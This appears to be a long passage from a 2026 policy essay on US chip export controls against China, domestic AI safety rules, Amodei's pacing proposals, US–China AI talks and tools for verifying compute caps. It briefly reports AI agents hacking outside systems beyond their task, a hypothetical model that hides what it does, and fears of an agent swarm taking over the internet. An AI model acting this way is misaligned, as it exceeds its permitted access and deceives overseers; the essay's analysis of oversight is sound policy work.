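The Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, and has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signers left open the possibility of making it law. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start." Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

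These controls could catch real problems, and a careful company would want all four. But a company can sign the Accord and keep developing models as fast as before.

### Foreign and domestic rules side by side

| Year | Chinese access to American chips | Rules for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tightened in October | Binding federal duty to report models above 10^26 operations |
| 2024 | Tightened in December, mainly for memory chips | Federal duty still in force; California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
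| 2025 | H20 sales stopped, then allowed; H200 sales approved | Federal duty repealed; California and New York adopted binding laws |
| 2026 | Eased for the H200 in January; tightened for rented compute in November | SB 53 in force; voluntary federal testing; voluntary Accord |

Under the safety argument, the government would tighten controls on China and then ask more of American labs as the US lead grew. In 2025 it instead loosened both sets of rules, giving commercial reasons for much of the loosening. In 2026 it became more cautious about both, but it used license requirements for Chinese companies and relied on promises from American ones.

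### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei had accepted this imbalance for some time. In his June 2026 essay, he wrote that transparency laws and chip controls were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible." He modeled his proposal for mandatory testing on how the government inspects aircraft.

By September he also wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

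1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each lab with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Their AI companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government help, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
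3. **Coordination with China.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and remote access while pursuing the third step. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that America seeks "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

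Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned much of this into proposals for legislation that November. Besides risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, he wanted to limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wanted any federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness.

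His 2025 argument left out a rule that applies to every American frontier lab. A law like this would supply one, so a careful lab wouldn't have to worry that a domestic competitor was skipping the same precautions.

### Why the size of the lead limits a slowdown

In the September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China (Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*). A simple calculation shows why. Suppose American labs are L months ahead and then work at a fraction r of their normal speed, while Chinese labs work at a fraction c of theirs. If both normally progress at the same rate, the lead lasts for:

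months = L / (c − r)

American labs with a six-month lead could work at half speed for 12 months before China, working at full speed, caught up. That would give them six extra months for safety work, equal to their lead. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 24 months, but the labs would still gain only six months.

If stricter controls or an agreement slowed China's AI development to three-quarters speed, American labs could work at half speed for 24 months and gain a full year.

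Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Chinese models are about four to eight months behind, which is less time than he wants, and doubling the compute gap might add only three months. Most of the extra time would have to come from slowing China further, which is why he cares about both chip controls and an eventual agreement. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China.

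The calculation probably makes a slowdown look harder than it is, because it treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. Chinese labs distill American models, so if American labs released stronger models less often, Chinese labs would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. The chip controls already in force, however, are not a reason to expect a further slowdown. Chinese labs have roughly kept pace since 2023 despite them, so c is already close to 1.

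Bauschard also doubts that "the lead" is a single quantity. China could be behind on model tests and ahead in factories or robotics, and a few months' advantage on a benchmark might not let either country defeat the other. If so, American labs could slow down by more than their lead without the military disaster that Amodei fears. But this depends on which abilities differ, because a gap in hacking ability could matter within weeks.

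### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

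Six weeks is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. In 2025, Amodei suggested almost the same share, six months out of two years. By that measure, Anthropic is doing what he said a leader should do.

But a delay by Anthropic alone does little while its competitors keep going, and its own smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, around 1 or 2 percent of the American lead. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number isn't very reliable, but even if it were ten times too low, the postponement would be only about a month.

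### The race as an argument against domestic rules

Critics say that the idea of a race with China makes caution at home harder, whatever advocates of chip controls intended. Trump's reaction to an order in May 2026 supports them. He described the order, which called for a voluntary preview of up to 90 days, as a threat to the American lead. The preview could have shortened that lead by three months at most, and probably by much less, since a company can work on its next model while officials examine the current one.

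Amodei gave this argument some support. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He meant this as a reason to widen the lead first. But neither he nor the government said how large a lead would be enough, and people who want the largest possible lead never reach the point of slowing down. In November, according to Mowshowitz, he argued instead that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to restrain China.

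One good reply from people who support chip controls for safety reasons is that they backed the restrictions they could get, since both parties were willing to restrict China but few politicians were willing to restrict American companies. This was truer of Congress than of the country as a whole. Biden had imposed a reporting requirement on AI developers without Congress, and California and New York passed laws regulating developers while the federal government was pushing for less regulation. Chip controls haven't lasted very well either, since Trump abandoned one of Biden's rules and weakened others.

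The other reply is that safety rules slow developers only a little, so the race is a poor reason to reject them. SB 53 mostly requires reports and published plans. Not everyone calling for a slowdown wants a large one. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing, said he meant a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). But Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing before release was reasonable but could slow developers a lot if it took too long.

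If safety rules delay developers that little, though, the United States doesn't need a lead over China to adopt them, and could have done so in 2022. It would need a lead for more demanding measures, such as a year of slower development, but its present lead is too short for those. The safety case for denying China compute is therefore strongest for measures in between, which might delay American developers by a few months. The US government hasn't required any of these.

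### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies design their own oversight. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who have the same skills and earn perhaps five times as much, and might soon apply for a job there. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

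This is a good objection to the voluntary version, but it is weaker against the law Amodei proposed two months later, since a government could pay and protect the evaluators and fine companies that obstructed them. Karpf would still worry that Amodei wants everyone to adopt practices Anthropic already has, which would burden its competitors more.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents the world's population and is independent of labs and governments. That would avoid the conflict of interest, but governments would still have to enforce the assembly's decision.

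### What spending the lead would look like

American labs have used some of their lead to be more cautious, but the government has required very little of that caution. Anthropic's delay and its embedded evaluators are examples of it. But Basu also cites a *New York Times* report which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI was well ahead of its Chinese competitors at the time.

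Amodei partly defends the earlier years by arguing that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak to show the behavior that researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, most of the benefit of a lead would come later, and the record up to 2025 isn't a fair test of it. But labs and governments could have used those years to train inspectors and pass laws, neither of which depends on how capable the models are.

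Using the lead now would mean slowing down somewhat. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this capability restraint and distinguishes it from safety progress and risk evaluation. A lab can do more of both without slowing down, so a larger safety budget doesn't show that it has used any of its lead.

Suppose an American lab finishes a model that is six months ahead of anything in China, and its evaluators find that the model sometimes hides what it is doing. The lab could wait two months before using the model to help build its successor, while researchers looked for the cause. Its American competitors would have to observe the same limit, or one of them would take the lead. If the problem remained, someone outside the company would need the power to extend the wait. At present, a federal official who learned of the problem could ask the lab to wait, but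 no AI safety law would let the official require it.

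## Whether chip denial has hindered agreement between rivals

The United States and China have continued to reach small agreements about AI while the United States has denied China its best chips. Since 2023 they have agreed to hold talks, to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to humans, and to open a channel for AI incidents, sometimes within weeks of new chip controls. None of these agreements limits compute, and neither government is known to have proposed a limit. Chip denial would probably be a much bigger obstacle to an agreement limiting compute than to these small agreements.

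### The talks from 2023 to May 2026

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, a month after BIS tightened the chip controls, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped design the controls, was one of the leaders of the American delegation. US officials said beforehand that American technology policy was not up for negotiation. At the meeting, the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about US restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

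The United States and China made more progress on a narrower subject in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been American policy since 2022, so the new part was China's agreement. The statement included no way to check compliance. Two weeks later, BIS tightened the controls again by restricting more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory and adding about 140 organizations to the Entity List.

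Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two governments agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals, but researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the visit had at least given the two countries a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI.

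### The dialogue, the incident channel and Shenzhen

On the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington in September, Trump wrote that "super intelligence", his name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The United States and China still agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents. A White House fact sheet announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for super intelligence incidents (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News'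 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The White House also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

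BIS announced its rule on rented compute on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't include that pledge. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. If Trump and Xi did make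 a military pledge, its terms are known only from Bessent's side.

| Meeting | US chip policy around that time | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Tightened a month earlier | Agreement to hold talks |
| Geneva, May 2024 | No major change | Talks, with no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Tightened two weeks later | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons |
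| Beijing, May 2026 | Eased in January | AI discussed; few specifics |
| Washington, September 2026 | No major change | Regular dialogue and incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Tightened three days earlier | Undefined "minimum guardrails"; by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions |

Chips came up in this diplomacy as a Chinese grievance or as goods to sell. Nothing public suggests that the two governments have ever negotiated over a cap on chips, data centers or training runs. They could have discussed one privately, but Trump's and Kratsios's statements make it unlikely that they did so in 2026.

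### Chinese statements and Chinese conduct

Chinese officials say chip controls damage cooperation. The day after BIS announced the November rule, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called it economic coercion and said it went against "common understandings" between the two countries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

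Xi had made the point more gently in September, when he told Trump that the right thing was to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*).

A government that wants chip controls loosened has reason to say they hinder agreement, whether or not they do. A canceled meeting, a withdrawn offer or a refusal to discuss AI risks would be better evidence. The Shenzhen summit went ahead, and Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The summit took place even though in October China's Commerce Ministry had declared its "resolute opposition" to a US order that stopped federal civilian agencies from using Chinese AI (Xinhua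 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

China has broken off talks with the United States in response to American actions on Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military contacts after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, and in July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. It responded very differently to the first major chip controls, which BIS issued in October 2022. Five weeks later, Xi met Biden in Bali and agreed to resume the climate talks.

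China has retaliated against chip controls mainly through trade. In December 2024, a day after BIS tightened the rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025, after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, and each side suspended its measure for a year.

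Asia Times (2026) summarizes a different argument from state media and commentators, who say that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. This argument is also partly a bargaining position.

### How Chinese researchers explain the obstacles

Chinese researchers have less reason to bargain, though few can write entirely freely about their government. In June 2026, five researchers at Fudan examined Anthropic's call for an option to pause frontier development, in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They doubted that a pause would happen, for several reasons:

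- Companies can train models secretly in private data centers, and no independent body exists to check them.
- Models would go through several generations while governments negotiated.
- Thousands of smaller developers would remain outside any agreement.
- Major states consider fast AI progress a matter of national security.

They were also suspicious of Anthropic, which had filed to go public three days before its call. They thought the company's offensive hacking work for the US National Security Agency made the call less persuasive. They didn't list chip controls among the obstacles, though the controls are one result of the state rivalry they described.

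The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state research bodies, is China's main organization for international talks on AI safety. It launched in February 2025, after more than two years of broad chip controls. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names three difficulties it would have in working with the United States: an uncertain future for the American testing office, the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Chip controls could have contributed to the hawkish attitudes, but they didn't prevent Chinese experts from building the association or the government from backing it.

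### Denial destroys trust

There are three plausible accounts of how chip denial affects cooperation. According to the first, it convinces Chinese leaders that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back, so they discount every American proposal, including sincere ones.

Some evidence suggests that chip denial has hindered agreement between rivals. The Chinese delegation used part of the only formal AI talks under Biden to complain about US restrictions, and the talks were not repeated. Amodei proposed a slowdown that would keep chips from China, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the proposal as proof that America seeks technological hegemony. Zilan Qian, who objects to calling export controls "safety", describes the same problem among researchers. A country has little reason for restraint if it expects to lose from an agreement whatever it does.

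On this account, timing might also matter. The November rule came less than two months after the two governments created a dialogue on AI risk. If Chinese officials thought the September understanding included an informal halt to new controls, they may now trust American promises less. But neither government has published such a commitment, and the phrase "common understandings" is vague enough to support almost any complaint.

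So far, the distrust hasn't visibly reduced what China will agree to on AI. The agreements reached within weeks of new controls are no weaker than those reached in calmer periods. Six meetings are too few to establish a pattern, and governments usually schedule summits long before they know what controls will be issued. Still, the meetings of 2024 and 2026 produced more than they would have if the controls had made talks about AI risk impossible.

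### Denial gives leverage

The second account is that a country short of chips will give something up to get them. It requires four things:

1. China wants American chips, or fears losing the ones it can get.
2. The United States is willing to supply them or to refrain from new controls.
3. It asks for AI safety commitments in exchange.
4. China believes the United States will keep its side of the deal.

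The first condition partly holds. Chinese companies still pay smugglers for Nvidia chips, and CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing was trying to forestall new export controls. But the Chinese government has discouraged even legal purchases. Bessent said after Shenzhen that there was a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was building its own supply, though he thought that supply was probably many years behind. A halt to new controls may therefore be a more attractive offer than more H200s.

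The second condition held in 2025, when the United States let H20 sales resume in connection with a deal on rare-earth magnets, and later suspended its affiliates rule. Chip controls can therefore help win concessions, but these concessions were on minerals, and China had created much of the pressure for the deals by restricting those minerals.

As far as is publicly known, the third condition has not been met. The US government did not ask for safety tests when it allowed H20 and H200 sales, and it attached no known demand to the November rule. Officials could have offered to delay the rule if Chinese labs began reporting their largest training runs. Instead, they issued it three days before the presidents met, when such an offer would have been most useful.

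Finally, US policy has changed so often since April 2025 that China has little reason to rely on American supply. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes this inconsistency mainly for its effect on allies, but a Chinese buyer deciding whether to build its own chips would face the same problem.

Chatham House argues more broadly that chips are not a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware, and countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which often requires only small models. It faults both Biden and Trump for treating chips as a prize to restrict or trade.

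This is a good argument against expecting to bargain with chips in 2035, but a weak one against bargaining with them now. If Chinese production grows quickly, the United States may have less to offer by 2030 than it has today. Supporters of controls who want to trade them for a treaty therefore have a reason to say soon what they would want in return, which the US government hasn't done.

### Separate tracks

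On the third account, the countries compete over chips and discuss shared dangers separately, and each activity has little effect on the other. This account best fits the record of modest agreements. Bessent described the military pledge this way. He said in an interview that it had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he said that American labs needed to keep their lead.

Perhaps the US and China haven't agreed to limit compute simply because neither government wants a limit. In that case, chip denial isn't needed to explain the lack of agreement. In 2026 the US government opposed strong AI regulation at home and rejected international control of AI in principle, and China's leaders want AI to drive economic growth.

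Miles Brundage, who led two of the early papers on compute, defends a deliberate version of the two-track approach in *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025). He and Werner accept that export controls have slowed China but think the controls only postpone the point when both countries have very powerful AI. They want the United States to compete hard while reassuring Beijing that it doesn't mean to use AI to undermine the Communist Party's rule. Without that reassurance, they argue, Chinese leaders might neglect safety or even go to war.

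So their two tracks aren't fully independent. China might tolerate a chip control from a country it expects to coexist with, but be alarmed by the same control from one it thinks wants to overthrow its government. Official statements about AI dominance may therefore themselves be an obstacle to agreement, and they are much easier to change than the controls.

### Cooperating without passing on technology

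Countries that keep competition and cooperation separate still have to decide what they can safely share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) starts with the Cold War example of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. RAND thinks earlier contact between experts helped. American officials had much less contact with China and Pakistan, and sharing with them proved harder, even though circumstances tended to favor it.

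AI safety techniques are more difficult to share because many of them also improve AI. RAND gives three examples:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can teach it American values or Communist Party ideology.
- A test of whether a model can hack could help someone train it to hack better.
- Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which help most where chips are scarce.

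Safer systems might also encourage an army to use AI in more places. American officials similarly worried that Pakistan might keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had better locks for them. RAND therefore recommends starting with less technical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting, and "red lines" that mark dangerous capabilities. Chinese rules on AI already require some incident reporting, so Americans might learn something too.

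The September incident channel is close to what RAND recommended twenty months earlier. It gives away almost no technology, so officials who support strict chip controls can support it too. But the same caution would hinder more ambitious agreements. An agreement to limit compute would probably require American and Chinese engineers to examine each other's hardware and agree on how to measure training, and RAND advises against that kind of technical contact for now.

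### The Cold War embargo

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the best historical evidence that denial and agreement can coexist. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used this informal body to keep computers, machine tools and other technology from the Soviet bloc. During that time, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreement and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, the intermediate-range missile treaty (INF) in 1987, and START in 1991.

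Even a scandal over the embargo didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from reaching an arms-control agreement. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and investigators found that Japanese and Norwegian companies had sold the Soviet Union the machinery to make them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty that December.

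The propeller case opens *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review* that draws three lessons from CoCom for today's controls:

1. **Controls expand.** Officials meant to restrict only military technology, but civilian and military uses were hard to separate. In the 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from products to the know-how for making them, which covered much more. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave suppliers more reason to cheat.
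2. **Controls leak.** The Soviet Union got embargoed goods through smuggling, spying and third countries. It fell behind mainly because its economy used technology badly, a weakness that China doesn't share.
3. **Controls strain alliances.** CoCom's members quarreled even though they faced a common military threat, and American attempts to punish foreign companies caused political crises.

The lessons about whether controls work also bear on agreement. If controls tend to expand, China can't be sure what it would gain by bargaining over the present ones. Leaks reduce what the United States can offer in negotiations. If the allies resent the controls, Washington may be unable to promise that a Dutch or Japanese supplier will keep to a bargain.

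The article also warns against exaggerating how much CoCom achieved. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The CIA found soon afterwards that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in the use of integrated circuits in weapons. By either assessment, the Soviet Union negotiated even though the embargo was hurting it.

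### Where the parallel fails

The arms-control treaties limited missiles, launchers and missile defenses, but not the computers and machine tools that CoCom embargoed. Soviet negotiators could therefore agree to limits on missiles without first settling what technology their country was allowed to buy.

The embargo also hadn't left the Soviet Union behind in the weapons being negotiated. When it signed SALT in 1972, it had about 1,600 land-based long-range missile launchers to America's 1,054, so it had something to give up and could expect roughly equal treatment.

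Export controls on AI chips restrict the same goods that a compute treaty would limit. American companies have about 16 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million. If a treaty allowed each country 5 million, the United States would have to switch off about two-thirds of its chips. China could nearly double its total, but only if it could make or buy the chips, so its negotiators would want the export controls lifted first. A cap proportional to what each country has now would require China to accept a nearly six-to-one disadvantage permanently.

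Countries have sometimes accepted unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. The present ratio for compute is much further from equal.

A cap on the size of single training runs would be easier to separate from export controls, so if the two governments ever discuss compute, chip denial would probably do the least harm to talks on such a cap. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 160,000 H100s for three months, less than 6 percent of the compute available to Chinese companies. China could therefore reach a cap at that level without buying another American chip. It would also gain from American labs being held to the same limit, while the United States would keep its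 advantage in running models.

### Why denial would make a compute limit harder

Judging by the record, chip denial has fairly clearly been compatible with modest agreements, including talks, a hotline and broad statements about human control. Such agreements require little of either country, and both would benefit if the agreements prevented an accidental war. The hotline hasn't yet been tested publicly, so its existence is better evidence that the two countries are willing to talk than that they would cooperate in a crisis.

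The same record offers almost no evidence about limits on compute, because nobody has tried to negotiate them. China's willingness to discuss AI risks three days after new controls doesn't show that it would let a rival cap its most important technology. The expectation that chip denial would matter more for compute limits than for talks is based on reasoning about what such limits would involve.

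The clearest problem is disclosure. Each country would need to know roughly how many chips the other had and where they were. If China declared its chips honestly, American investigators would learn which companies held smuggled ones and could use the list to find the sellers and cut off the supply. The declaration would also reveal how many chips Huawei can make, which would help US officials decide what equipment to restrict next.

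Under the present controls, Chinese negotiators could not declare chips as safely as Soviet negotiators could declare missile launchers, because the Soviets did not have to say where the machine tools used to make them had come from. The United States could promise not to use the declarations for enforcement, or offer an amnesty for chips already in China. Either concession would be hard for officials who have spent years trying to stop chip smuggling, and China would have to believe that the next president would honor it.

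## Whether chip controls could be turned into tools for verifying agreements

Export controls have given the United States some of the tools it would need to check that China was keeping to a limit on AI training, including a working definition of an AI chip and checks on who rents large amounts of compute. They have also created interest in a cheap way to locate chips. But they have done much less to reveal what a large cluster is computing, which is the hardest thing to verify, and they have given China good reasons to distrust any American device that could reveal it.

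### What chip denial has produced

| Tool | Use in export control | Use in checking a mutual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip definitions | TPP helps decide which chips need a license | Both countries could apply the same measure to Nvidia's and Huawei's chips |
| Sales records | Sellers show that shipments to China stay within the permitted share | A count of American chips sold legally, but not of smuggled or Chinese-made ones |
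| Customer checks | Data centers find out whether large customers are Chinese | A list of large Chinese rentals abroad |
| Inspections | Officials check that exported chips are where the buyer said | Practice in counting chips on site |
| Location checks | Would show whether someone had diverted an exported chip | Evidence of where declared chips are |
| On-chip security | Might let a seller restrict a chip after export | A possible way to prove what a chip has run |

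Chip companies developed most on-chip security for cloud customers who wanted to protect their data. The export controls mainly prompted proposals to extend it.

The customer checks could help soonest. The November 2026 rule starts at about 760 H100s, far fewer than a very large training run needs, so a data center that follows it should already know about any Chinese customer using enough chips for one. This is useful because Chinese developers do train models abroad. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

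But these tools mostly cover exports and foreign customers. China would want the same information about American companies, and the US government has collected little of it since the repeal of the 2023 reporting order.

### What inspectors would have to show

Suppose the United States and China agree that no developer in either country will use more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model, roughly what Grok 4 took. Using that much compute in nine months takes about 53,000 H100s, so inspectors could ignore small clusters and focus on any collection of chips approaching that size.

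*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of problem into two parts: each country has to show that it has described its declared uses of compute accurately, and that it has no undeclared ones. To verify the training cap, inspectors would need to know where the chips are, whether any large stock is hidden, and what the big clusters are doing.

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so an agreement that used several could still be verified if one failed. The table sorts the main technical tools by the ratings in Ansari's April 2026 review.

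| What inspectors must establish | Tools | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared chips are | Inspection of data centers | Ready now |
| | Chip registry; software location checks | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| That no large stock is hidden | Trade data; power monitoring; monitoring of chip factories | Ready now, at least for rough detection |
| What large clusters are doing | Classifying the work from power use and network traffic | Ready now if the operator cooperates |
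| | Training records that inspectors can partly rerun; on-chip counters | Needs research and development |
| | Chips that start a run only when every party approves | Speculative |

### Locating the declared chips

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds, the signal has gone at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Frankfurt and can't be in China. A slow reply shows much less, because the network may be slow.

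Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough to check chips' locations by timing their responses, at a cost of under $1 million over several years. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late. Belfield puts the delay at a few microseconds, which would be far harder to measure.

An export officer mainly needs to know that a chip isn't in China. Inspectors checking a cap on AI training would need to know which Chinese data center the chip was in, which would require trusted servers nearby. If a chip replies to a server within one millisecond, for example, it is within 150 kilometers of that server. China would have to accept those servers on its territory, and the United States would have to accept Chinese servers near its own data centers.

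### Finding hidden chips

A site with 53,000 H100s would draw roughly 75 megawatts, including cooling. Satellites can detect the heat from a site that large, and its electricity has to come from the grid or on-site generators. But many ordinary data centers use as much power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

A government could also spread the chips over many small sites. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it's unclear whether this method can keep up with the largest training runs.

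People may be a better source than satellites, because a secret project of this size would need engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs close to ready for use, but note that success depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. A government that punishes leaks severely would be harder to check this way.

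Countries can use satellites, trade data and spies without the other side's help or trust. IFP cites Project Vela, the American program for detecting secret Soviet nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban. A tool that one country attaches to the other's computers would need that help and trust.

### Checking what a cluster is doing

Thousands of chips training one model tend to work in step, so their power use rises and falls together, while chips answering users' questions draw power more evenly. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The operators in those tests weren't disguising their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who do.

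A lab's records could look honest even if it had broken a limit on training compute. For example, the lab could stop a run at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, rename the model, and train it for another 2 × 10^26, so that one large run looked like two smaller ones. To catch this, inspectors would need to know what each run started from. Under Yonadav Shavit's proposal, chips would regularly save copies of the model during training and record a digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors could then rerun a few stretches of the training on a computer that both sides trusted and check that the results matched. Shavit says that researchers still need to develop secure and efficient ways to do this.

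The accounts also have to be nearly complete. Suppose China declares a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can confirm what 90 percent of them did. If China linked the other 100,000 together, they could do almost twice the permitted amount of training in nine months.

Counters built into the chips would leave less room for error, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to be in enough chips. If work began in 2026, that would be roughly 2032 to 2034. Ansari thinks that by some point between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing may have spread to too many countries for a few governments to impose them.

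Network taps and power meters look more promising for an agreement this decade, because operators could add them to existing data centers. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers have done much more work. For now, inspectors would have to rely on visits, interviews and intelligence, which would be intrusive and leave considerable doubt.

### The Chip Security Act

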